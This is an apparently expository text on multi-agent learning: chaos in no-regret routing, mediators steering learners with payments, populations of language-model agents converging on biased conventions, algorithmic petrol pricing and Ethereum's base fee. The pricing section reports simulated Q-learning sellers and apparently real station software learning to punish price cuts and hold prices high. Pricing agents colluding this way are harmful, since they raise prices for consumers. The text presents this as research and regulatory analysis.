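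The agents can meet this limit without settling. Suppose four agents choose among six resources, and an agent's cost is the number of agents using its resource. If they all choose differently, each has a cost of 1. Roughgarden describes a pattern in which they use only resources 0, 2 and 4, or only 1, 3 and 5, with two agents sharing one resource and the other two alone. If they cycle through all such arrangements, each agent's average cost is 1.5. None of them has any regret, because always using any single resource would also have given an average cost of 1.5.

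The limit can be too loose to be informative. On two identical roads where the delay equals the number of drivers on the road, the worst possible outcome, with everyone on one road, has only twice the minimum total delay, so a limit of 2.5 rules out nothing. However, *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) shows that under mild conditions the limit falls towards 4/3 as the number of agents grows.

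Smoothness arguments also cover some auctions. Roughgarden shows that bidders with vanishing regret in simultaneous second-price auctions achieve at least half the greatest possible total value, even if their bids never settle. This result requires restrictions on the bids and on how bidders value combinations of goods. But some games are not smooth for any finite λ and μ. In certain games where agents build a network, for example, a single agent's switch could disconnect the network and make the cost infinite.

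### Why more drivers can make learning chaotic

The limits above assume small regret, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population of drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads. Each road's delay is proportional to the number of drivers on it. The only equilibrium also minimises total delay, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

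Suppose the roads are identical and each driver's delay in seconds equals the number of drivers on the same road. Every day, each driver multiplies the probability of choosing each road by 0.99 for every second of delay on it, and rescales the probabilities. If slightly more than half of D drivers use one road, the next day's deviation from half is about 1 − 0.005D times the old one. With 300 drivers this factor is −0.5, so they overshoot but soon settle. With more than about 398 drivers it is below −1, and each correction is larger than the last.

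| Drivers | Long-run share on one road | Average delay | Delay at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50% | 175 seconds | 175 seconds |
| 500 | alternates between 14% and 86% | 378 seconds | 250 seconds |
| 1,000 | alternates between 0.7% and 99.3% | 986 seconds | 500 seconds |

As the population grows, the average cost approaches twice the equilibrium cost. A smaller learning rate only raises the number of drivers at which the trouble starts. In general, let ε be the learning rate (0.01 here), b the first road's share at equilibrium, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the delays that each driver adds to the two roads. Chotibut and colleagues show that the equilibrium is unstable when

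$$(k_1+k_2)\,D\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} > \frac{2}{b(1-b)}$$

If the roads differ, so that the equilibrium isn't an even split, large enough demand makes the shares chaotic instead of alternating.

These are potential games, in which the continuous learning equation always converges, but the proof of convergence fails here because the drivers learn in discrete steps. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share on each road is still exactly its equilibrium value, even when the daily shares are chaotic. A traffic engineer who looked only at yearly averages would see the equilibrium split between the roads, even if drivers were waiting far too long.

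These drivers don't contradict Roughgarden's theorem, because their regret isn't small. With 500 drivers, someone who always took the same road would have waited 250 seconds on average, so each driver's regret is 128 seconds per day, which equals the excess delay. Multiplicative weights is known as a no-regret rule, but its guarantee requires a learning rate suited to the size of the costs and the number of rounds.

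Drivers could reduce their learning rates over time, but the guarantee may then take very long to become useful. Chotibut and colleagues quote a standard bound under which 500 drivers would need about three years of daily updates to guarantee a regret below 5% of the equilibrium delay, and 76 years to guarantee one below 1%. Actual learning may be faster than the bound implies. But if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, a population that grows in proportion to √t can keep the system chaotic for ever.

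Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related rule did not settle and performed worse than simple greedy choices.

Several papers test whether the problem depends on the details of the learning rule:

- *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) proves the same kind of chaos for a wider family of rules.
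- *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that memory loss can prevent chaos, but that agents who forget still become unstable if they respond too sharply to differences in cost.
- Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, let agents learn faster when both roads have performed about equally well and more slowly when one is clearly better. Chaos still appears in large populations.
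- *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which complex behaviour persists when agents have different learning rates.

An operator who controls all the agents can avoid the instability by reducing their learning rates in proportion to demand, or by letting only some of them update each day. This is harder when separate companies choose the rates, because each company's rate may be safe by itself but the total demand makes the system unstable. A fee market that adjusts its price in fixed steps can overshoot in a similar way.

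Chotibut and colleagues identify a trapping region, an interval that the share of drivers on a road eventually enters and never leaves, even when the drivers' behaviour is chaotic. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove a similar result for adaptive learning rates. In the example with identical roads, the interval is 14% to 86% for 500 drivers but 0.2% to 99.8% for 1,000, so the guarantee becomes almost worthless as the population grows.

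### Paying learners to choose an equilibrium

A designer can also change the rewards. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches the agents play and can pay them, but not fine them, to steer them to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator assumes only that the agents have small regret, counting the payments.

Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that each agent plays a single action at the chosen equilibrium. If $x_i$ is the probability that agent i plays its chosen action, its payment is

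$$p_i = x_i\Big(c + 1 - \prod_{j\ne i} x_j\Big)$$

An agent that plays the action chosen for it gets a small bonus c, plus 1 if any other agent deviates. If nobody else deviates, the chosen action is already a best response. If somebody does, the payment of 1 covers anything the agent could have gained from another action. In both cases the bonus makes the chosen action better than any other by at least c, so an agent with small regret can't keep playing other actions for long.

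The stag hunt is again an example, here with payoffs rescaled to 1 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 0.75 for hunting hare. Two agents that both hunt hare have no reason to change. With the payments, hunting stag earns 1 + c whatever the other agent does, so both switch. Neither agent is then hunting stag alone, so the mediator no longer has to pay the compensation of 1.

Let R(N) be a limit on each agent's regret after N rounds. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem for games without a sequence of moves sets

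$$\delta = \frac{4nR(N)}{N}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\delta}$$

for n agents. Once N is large enough for c to be at most 1, each agent's average payment is at most 2√δ, and so is the distance between the frequencies of the actual outcomes and the chosen equilibrium. A distance of 0.1 means that 5% of rounds end in some other outcome.

With regret of √N, both limits shrink like $N^{-1/4}$. Two agents need about ten million rounds to bring them down to 0.1, and 100 agents need about 26 billion. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to optimise these constants, so the true numbers may be much lower.

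The total payment must keep growing, although the average payment vanishes. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in every game. This is because agents with small regret can ignore the payments often enough to exhaust the budget and still spend almost all their time at a worse equilibrium.

The mediator must also choose an equilibrium for the average payment to approach zero. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to keep paying each agent at least 2 per round to offset the gain from defecting.

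Some targets require information as well as payments. The mediator could get the couple in the opera and football game to go to a randomly chosen event together by tossing a coin each night and recommending the same event to both. Following the recommendation is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that payments alone can't always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise, but that payments and recommendations together can.

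The theorem doesn't cover Q-learning agents that keep exploring at a fixed rate, because they never stop playing inferior actions. A short calculation for the stag hunt shows that, at T = 0.2, the mediator needs a bonus of about 0.34 to make both agents hunt stag 95% of the time. The average payment, including compensation, is then 0.37 per agent in every round, for ever.

Adding agents also makes steering harder when a game has a sequence of moves and the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make. Zhang and colleagues construct a stag hunt with n agents in which only rare situations let the mediator reward stag hunting without also paying for it at the good equilibrium. Each payment must be more than n/2 times the game's largest payoff to make up for this rarity, which means more than 50 times with 100 agents. If the mediator can raise its largest payment over time, steering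 is possible, but the limits shrink only like $N^{-1/8}$, so reducing them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times as many.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

The original method requires the mediator to know the game, or at least that its target is an equilibrium. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. A learner responds to its whole history, so the mediator can't simply raise the payment for an action until the agent switches to it. If the agent has done better in the past than any single action would have, it can ignore new payments for a long time without building up regret.

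The mediator plays a zero-sum game against the agent, choosing non-negative payments to keep the agent's total reward low. At equilibrium, the payments offset the agent's preferences between actions. If one action is worth 0.7 to the agent and another 0.3, the mediator pays 0.4 more for the second, so its average payments reveal the difference in value. With several agents, the mediator uses signals to study each one separately.

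The number of rounds the method needs grows like a power of M, the number of possible joint actions, and no method can avoid growth of this kind. For thirty agents with two actions each, M is more than a billion.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer rounds. It learns payoff differences to within ε in on the order of Mn³/ε² rounds. For ten agents with two actions each, Mn³ is about a million, while the corresponding figure for the earlier method is about 10¹⁷. For thirty agents, Mn³ is still about 3 × 10¹³.

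Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator can also learn and steer at the same time in games with a sequence of moves, even though it sees only one outcome per round. The distance from the target shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/4}$ and the average payment roughly like $N^{-1/8}$. But the agents must keep a separate learning record for each label the mediator shows them, and a company's program may not work that way.

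*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses a mean-field game to avoid the growth in the number of joint actions in very large populations. The mediator doesn't know the agents' rewards or how their actions change their states. In each round it sees the fraction of agents in each state taking each action, plus the experience of one randomly chosen agent. It then chooses payments that encourage informative behaviour and move the population towards the best distribution that a single shared strategy can produce. The average shortfall from that distribution tends to zero.

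This result needs stronger assumptions. The crowd must not affect how agents move between states. Each agent's regret must also be small over every stretch of rounds, not just those that begin with the first round, so that an agent that did well earlier cannot ignore new payments. The payments might never vanish. Widmer and colleagues prove only that the average payment is eventually no higher than under a baseline scheme that makes the target an equilibrium by cancelling differences in the agents' rewards. That baseline may itself be expensive.

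Steering can also serve someone who doesn't share the designer's goals. The payment scheme works for any equilibrium at which each agent plays a single action, including the worst one, so a rival could move agents from hunting stag to hunting hare with average payments that shrink toward zero. A participant may also be able to steer without paying. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes how a player who knows both sides' payoffs can use its own actions to steer a no-regret learner and earn about as much as if it could commit to a strategy in advance. Keeping an agent's payoffs secret gives some protection, because a player that can't pay generally can't learn those payoffs without knowing more about how the agent learns.

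## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Nobody has derived a learning equation for language-model agents, but researchers can measure how a model responds to each situation it might face and calculate from those responses what a large population would do. Two studies have done this, one with agents trying to agree on a word and the other with agents choosing between opposing opinions. Large groups were more predictable than small ones in the first study and at least as likely to get stuck in the second. In both studies, the predictable outcome could be one that an agent on its own would usually not choose.

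### Agreeing on a word

In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word without seeing the other's choice, and both gain if the words match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play this game with ten letters as the words (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

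Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, where a round contains as many interactions as there are agents. Groups built on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move.

The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. With no history, the model picks M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. A preference for M appears after two mismatches in a row. An agent that played M and then Q goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that played Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences steer the whole group towards M, and a test of the model's first choice would not detect them.

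Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing published research. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models Barrie and Törnberg questioned thought the game had only two players. If agents had followed the recommendation strictly, different pairs would have settled on different words and the group would never have agreed. Memorised research also doesn't explain why groups favour one letter over another. For safety, whether deployed agents would repeat the behaviour matters more than where it came from, and a model that recognises a textbook game may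 act differently elsewhere.

### Replacing the model with a table

Querying a model for every choice is impractical in large populations, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the models' choice probabilities in advance. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. They recorded the probability of each word for every memory, then simulated the agents' choices from the resulting table.

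They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (from Alibaba's Qwen family). The eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", came from a benchmark for stereotypes, but in the game they are only labels to match. In a check on 64 memories, the model's written answers differed significantly from the table in four cases, about as many as expected by chance.

The table never changes during a run. An agent adapts through changes in its memory while the model's weights stay fixed, so these experiments don't cover populations of models that developers keep retraining. All the agents in a population also use the same table, so the experiments don't cover mixtures of different models either.

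### Certainty above a critical size

Flint and colleagues ran most populations 1,000 times, starting every agent with an empty memory. The larger the population, the larger the share of runs in which the agents agreed on one particular word. Above a critical population size, they settled on that word in every run that reached agreement.

| Model | Words | Effect of population size |
|---|---|---|
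| Llama 3.1 | short, tall | The same word wins every run with as few as two agents |
| QwQ-32B | Black, White | Chance affects the winner up to about 10,000 agents |
| GPT-4o | White, African | "African" wins 62.6% of runs, then 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the population grows |
| Llama 3.1 | straight, gay | A single agent prefers "straight", but groups of six or more favour "gay" |
| Llama 3.1 | old, young; less, more | Large populations never agree |

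In large groups, individual random choices average out, as they did when robots tossed coins to choose an aisle, so even a weak systematic preference can decide the outcome.

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) explains the same pattern with a model in which agents learn from samples of one another's beliefs. Without bias, one word eventually wins by luck, and the number of rounds this takes is proportional to the number of agents. A weak bias therefore has more time to determine the outcome in a larger population. When GPT-4o agents had to name an object "Dog" or "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

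Results from small groups can thus mislead a tester. Small groups of GPT-4o agents regularly settle on either "White" or "African", but a deployment with thousands of agents would choose the same word every time. Someone who ran only a few small groups might conclude that the agents had no strong collective bias. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess from individual agents. Given "her" and "his", single agents built on the four models make nearly identical first choices, but groups of 24 tend towards "her" with QwQ-32B and Phi-4 and towards "his" with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

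The opposite happened in randomly drawn games, where Q-learning became less stable as agents were added. But the naming game gives both agents in a pair the same payoff, so it lacks the conflicts of interest that keep agents changing their strategies in many random games.

### The mean-field equation

To explain why large populations behave so consistently, Flint and colleagues track the fraction $x_k$ of agents with each possible memory k. In the limit of a very large population,

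$$\dot x_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. One unit of time gives each agent one interaction on average. The sum adds the agents that arrive at memory k, including any that return to it immediately, and the last term removes agents from memory k when they interact. Unlike a mean-field game, the equation doesn't assume that agents choose best responses, because it uses the responses measured from the model.

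A simplified case shows how the responses determine the winner. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction and repeat any word that matched. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B with probability a, and one that said B switches to A with probability b. If y is the fraction of choices that are B, the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (a-b)\,y\,(1-y)$$

This is the replicator equation for two types whose fitness differs by a − b. With a = 0.97 and b = 0.95, B rises from 50% to 98% of choices in about 195 interactions per agent. If 70% of agents choose A at first, B takes about 42 interactions longer to reach 98%. Because first choices only set the starting point, a large population can overturn the preference of its individual members. In a small population, A may win by chance before B's slight advantage has much effect.

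With a longer memory, the equation can have several stable resting points. Flint and colleagues checked the two points where all agents remember only the same word, by calculating whether small deviations grow or shrink. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable in all eleven pairs. The certain outcome in their simulations therefore depends on every agent starting with an empty memory. A large population that already agreed on the other word would keep using it, so a designer could predict the outcome when memories start empty but couldn't guarantee it for other starting conditions.

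The equation also explains why some populations never agree. For Llama 3.1 with "less" and "more", both points of agreement are unstable, so a large population keeps using both words. With "old" and "young", one point is unstable and the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable. In these cases, small groups can agree early by chance, but adding agents removes that possibility.

### Choosing between two opinions

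*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can see every other agent's opinion. The experiments use nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "gun control" and "gun rights" to "pizza" and "pasta", mostly with groups of 50 agents. At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and replies with the opinion it supports. It has no memory and doesn't see its own previous opinion.

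Let m be the fraction of agents holding the first opinion minus the fraction holding the second, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone holds the first. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\beta(m+h)\right]$$

The number h measures the model's bias towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly it responds to the majority and its own bias together. Writing out the hyperbolic tangent gives

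$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\beta(m+h)}}{e^{\beta(m+h)}+e^{-\beta(m+h)}}$$

This is the softmax rule for an agent whose two options are worth m + h and −(m + h). The exploration rate is T = 1/β, so a large β means little exploration. If agreement is worth 1 and disagreement −1, m is the agent's average gain from meeting a random member of the group.

The exploration rate here describes the model's measured behaviour and differs from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly affected the fitted curves. The wording of the prompt mattered more. The formula fitted all five wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried, but β and h shifted enough that some pairs could get stuck under one wording and not another.

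### When a group stays stuck against its own bias

The group is at rest when the average opinion it produces equals the one its members see, which requires

$$m = \tanh\beta(m+h)$$

This is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium in the coordination game just described. Suppose that h is positive, so the model favours the first opinion. A group stuck on the second opinion would have m = −s for some positive s. Substituting this and solving for h gives

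$$h = s - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\,s$$

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. The right-hand side has a maximum, and if h is above it, no value of s satisfies the equation and the group can't rest on the second opinion. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = \sqrt{1-1/\beta}$, so a group can stay stuck only if β is above 1 and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\frac1\beta} - \frac1\beta\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}$$

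For β = 2, s is 0.707 and the limit on |h| is about 0.27. With h = 0.2 and the same β, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if more than about 72% of the group already hold the other opinion, the pressure to conform outweighs the bias, and the group moves to a state in which about 94% hold that opinion.

In a finite group this state is only metastable, because random choices will eventually carry the group back over the 72% mark. By a standard calculation for this kind of model, every ten additional agents multiply the expected wait by about 1.5 in this example. A group of 50 may escape quickly, but a group of 500 would take tens of millions of times as long. Larger groups therefore follow their bias more reliably from a balanced start, but they also stay stuck longer after a bad one.

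De Marzo and colleagues found that the initial split of opinion affected where groups of agents using Google's Gemma 3 27B ended up on one topic but not on another. Groups that began evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs moved towards each option, and when 90% did, virtually every run stayed with that option. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" ended up favouring renewable energy whatever the initial split, because the model's bias was too strong for an opposing majority to overcome.

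The fitted values of β and h imply that Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used to represent ChatGPT. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to have fewer such pairs because they followed the majority less closely. The researchers tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of agents against the model's bias. It correctly separated the groups that stayed against the bias from those that recovered.

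These shares measure how often a group can end up going against its model's tendency, which the researchers call collective misalignment. They don't measure how often the result is harmful, since the model's tendency may itself be undesirable and some of the pairs are trivial. They also apply only when there are two options, because with three or more, a group could split in ways that a single number m can't describe.

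A committed minority, meaning agents that never change their position, can move a group from one stable state to another. De Marzo and colleagues added such agents to a group and later removed them. If the group could be stable at either opinion, a large enough minority changed the group's opinion permanently. Otherwise, the group returned to its original opinion. Removing the cause of a change therefore doesn't necessarily reverse it, as in the stag hunt where a brief rise in exploration permanently ended cooperation. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to replace an established word ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word.

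A developer who tests each agent alone would see only its usual preference. But the developer can test for this problem without a large population by showing a single agent lists with different majorities and estimating β and h from its responses.

### Why larger groups failed to agree in an earlier experiment

An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), found that larger groups had more difficulty agreeing. It used a similar set-up, but the agents had no reason to prefer either of the two options, so h was zero. For most models, β fell as the group grew. Near full agreement, each agent dissents with probability about $e^{-2\beta}$, so N agents all agree much of the time only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Agreement became practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B,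 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models and attributed the limit to difficulty reading long lists. The models identified a 75% majority at every group size, but some missed a slight majority in a long list of names. When Itkin added the vote count to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the count, so the limit seems to be disappearing as models improve.

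De Marzo and colleagues (2026) also tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. β stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size, while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck. The effect of size therefore depends partly on what each agent has to read. Agents in the naming game read at most five past interactions, whatever the population size, while those in the opinion experiments read a list that grows with the group.

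### Agents that see only their neighbours

In both main studies, every agent could meet or see every other, but a deployed agent usually interacts with a limited set of others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed those from the naming-game tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had four neighbours.

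The exceptions show that the network can matter as much as the model. With GPT-4o and the words "she" and "he", "she" won every run in populations of 5,000 or more when any two agents could meet. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. As populations of identical agents grow, they can therefore become almost certain to reach opposite outcomes, depending on which agents can meet.

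Fixed neighbours also let Llama 3.1 populations agree on "old" or "young", which they never did at these sizes when any two agents could meet. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. But even on networks, only a minority of runs in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reached a single convention within 400 rounds.

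Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether measurements of a single agent can still predict what happens on a network. Their agents, built on the small model Mistral 7B, decide whether to share a social media post after learning how many of their contacts have shared it. An agent shares a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts have. The fraction of contacts is the same in both cases, so a rule like P(m), which depends only on fractions, would give the same probability.

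Predictions based on fractions alone were wrong about how far posts would spread, and the errors grew when agents differed more in their number of contacts. When Baumann and Starnini measured the response separately for each number of contacts, their predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 agents, including the proportion of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely. To predict how a population will behave from tests of one agent, a designer therefore has to test that agent with as many contacts as it will have in use.

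## Observations of deployed learning systems

Researchers can't restart a deployed system from different strategies or remove half its agents, so they have to work from whatever records it leaves. German petrol stations and the public blockchain Ethereum both leave detailed records. The main results on the long-run behaviour of automatic bidders for online advertising space come from proofs and simulations.

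### Petrol stations that set prices by software

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to its vendors, the software sets a price based on a station's costs, sales and prices, along with its rivals' prices, then uses the resulting sales to choose the next price.

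No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four aspects of pricing: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

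Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because better managers might both adopt the software and earn more. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that the brand's headquarters was supporting the software. This method isolates the software's effect only if the brand's decision did not affect margins in any other way. If a brand changed its general pricing policy in the same months, the estimate would also include the effect of that change.

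By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and the wholesale cost, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations that had no rivals or were the only adopter in their market. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition between stations.

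The estimates depend heavily on how the researchers identified adopters. In an earlier version of the study, released under the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits instead of four. They classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9% on average. The result for pairs was similar in both versions. Prices rose by 4 cents a litre when both stations in a two-station market adopted, but neither prices nor margins changed when only one did.

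The 2021 version also reports that margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted. The data run from January 2016 to December 2018, and most stations adopted in mid-2017. In most of these markets, the data therefore cover only about six months of higher margins, which is too short to establish whether the increase lasted. A year's delay is what we would expect if the programs needed time to learn, but it also leaves time for other causes to affect margins.

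### Learning to punish price cuts

Simulations show how learning programs could keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning sellers compete repeatedly on price. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. The researchers found the same behaviour when they changed the number of sellers, their costs or the demand.

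This differs from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which Q-learning agents end up defecting almost all the time. Those agents ignore what the other did in the last round, so neither can punish the other. Agents whose strategies depend on past prices can punish each other, but the Q-learning equation used in most of the theory doesn't cover them.

Fast reactions make punishment more effective. Suppose two stations each earn €100 a day at a high price and €60 at a low one, and a station that undercuts its rival earns €180 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a day to respond, undercutting gains €80, and two days of low prices at both stations cancel the gain. If the rival takes 15 minutes, the gain is 83 cents, and half an hour of low prices cancels it.

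The petrol stations behaved somewhat like the simulated sellers. Where all the stations in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Faster reactions were one of the signs the researchers used to identify adopters, which partly explains the quick response to cuts but not the difference between cuts and rises.

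It is still uncertain whether the stations' software learned to punish. Assad and colleagues cite Milgrom and Roberts's result that agents can't reach a collusive equilibrium if they learn only from their rivals' past responses and maximise their immediate profit. The researchers found a detailed description of only one vendor's software, that of a2i Systems. Its method seems closer to this kind of learning than to Q-learning, but the description doesn't make clear whether the software plans ahead. The researchers also cite models in which algorithms raise prices without collusion, for example because the programs make similar mistakes.

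Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets before stations use them, and flag any program that punishes price cuts. Such a test needs to include several programs at once. The researchers saw no effect on petrol prices in markets with a single adopter, so a regulator who tested one program against human price-setters might have seen none either.

### How Ethereum sets its base fee

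Nobody owns Ethereum, and its rules are public. Computers in the network collect transactions into blocks, one every 12 seconds, and measure the work each transaction requires in units called gas. To have a transaction included, a user must pay at least the current base fee for each unit of gas. Since August 2021, the network has adjusted this fee automatically after every block:

$$b_{n+1} = b_n\left(1+\frac18\cdot\frac{g_n-B}{B}\right)$$

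Here $b_n$ is the base fee for block n, $g_n$ is the gas the block used, and B is the target, which is half a block's maximum gas. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) gives the target as 30 million gas, twice its original value. If the fee is 40 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency unit) and a block uses 45 million gas, 50% above the target, the fee rises by one-eighth of 50%, to 42.5 gwei. A full block would instead raise it to 45 gwei, and an empty one would lower it to 35.

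The fee can overshoot if many users value their transactions at about the same amount. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a limit of 1,000 transactions per block and a target of 500. Before each block, 3,000 users arrive, and the most they will pay is spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract exactly 500 of them. At a fee of 216, 1,400 are willing to pay, so the block is full and the fee rises to 243. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 212.6, which fills the block after it. A short calculation shows that a fee starting near 225 would settle there only if the step size were below about 0.044 instead of 0.125.

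Leonardos and colleagues prove that for every step size, some pattern of demand makes the fee chaotic, even if demand never changes. As with the drivers choosing between two roads, a smaller step only means that chaos requires heavier or more uniform demand. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that, under constant demand, the fee eventually enters the range within 12.5% of its equilibrium value and never leaves. That range is a trapping region for the fee, but it doesn't limit the swings in block size. In the example, it runs from 197 to 253, which includes both fees that fill a block and fees that nobody will pay.

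### Meeting a target without settling

The network's designers wanted blocks to match the target size on average, and the rule approximately achieves this whether or not the fee settles. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875, so one of each lowers it by about 1.6%. If blocks are always either full or empty, 53.1% must be full to keep the fee from drifting downwards, which makes the average block 6.3% larger than the target.

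Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, prove that this is the worst case. They also prove that the long-run average can't be below the target. Since ln(1 + z) is never more than z, the update rule gives

$$\frac{g_n-B}{B} \ge 8\ln\frac{b_{n+1}}{b_n}$$

When we add this up over N blocks, the intermediate fees cancel, so the average excess over the target is at least 8/N times the logarithm of the ratio of the last fee to the first. This lower bound approaches zero as N grows if the fee stays between two positive limits.

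The proof uses only the fee rule and those limits, not any assumption about how users choose their bids. The guarantee about the average would therefore still hold if users' software learned to anticipate the fee. The limits do require enough demand to meet the target when the fee is low, since otherwise the fee would keep falling and blocks would stay below the target.

The same researchers compared the bounds with 2.2 million blocks from the rule's first year. The average block was 2.9% larger than the target, within the predicted range of 0 to 6.3%. The excess stayed near that level even as the base fee fell from around 100 gwei in January 2022 to around 10 in August. It fell to about 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it selects block creators, though the researchers could only guess why.

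Individual blocks varied far more. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined the first weeks of the new rule. During 450 blocks with fairly stable demand, or about an hour and a half, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung between empty and full. The theory predicts this behaviour, but random changes in demand can also cause swings, and the two causes can't be separated in a record this short.

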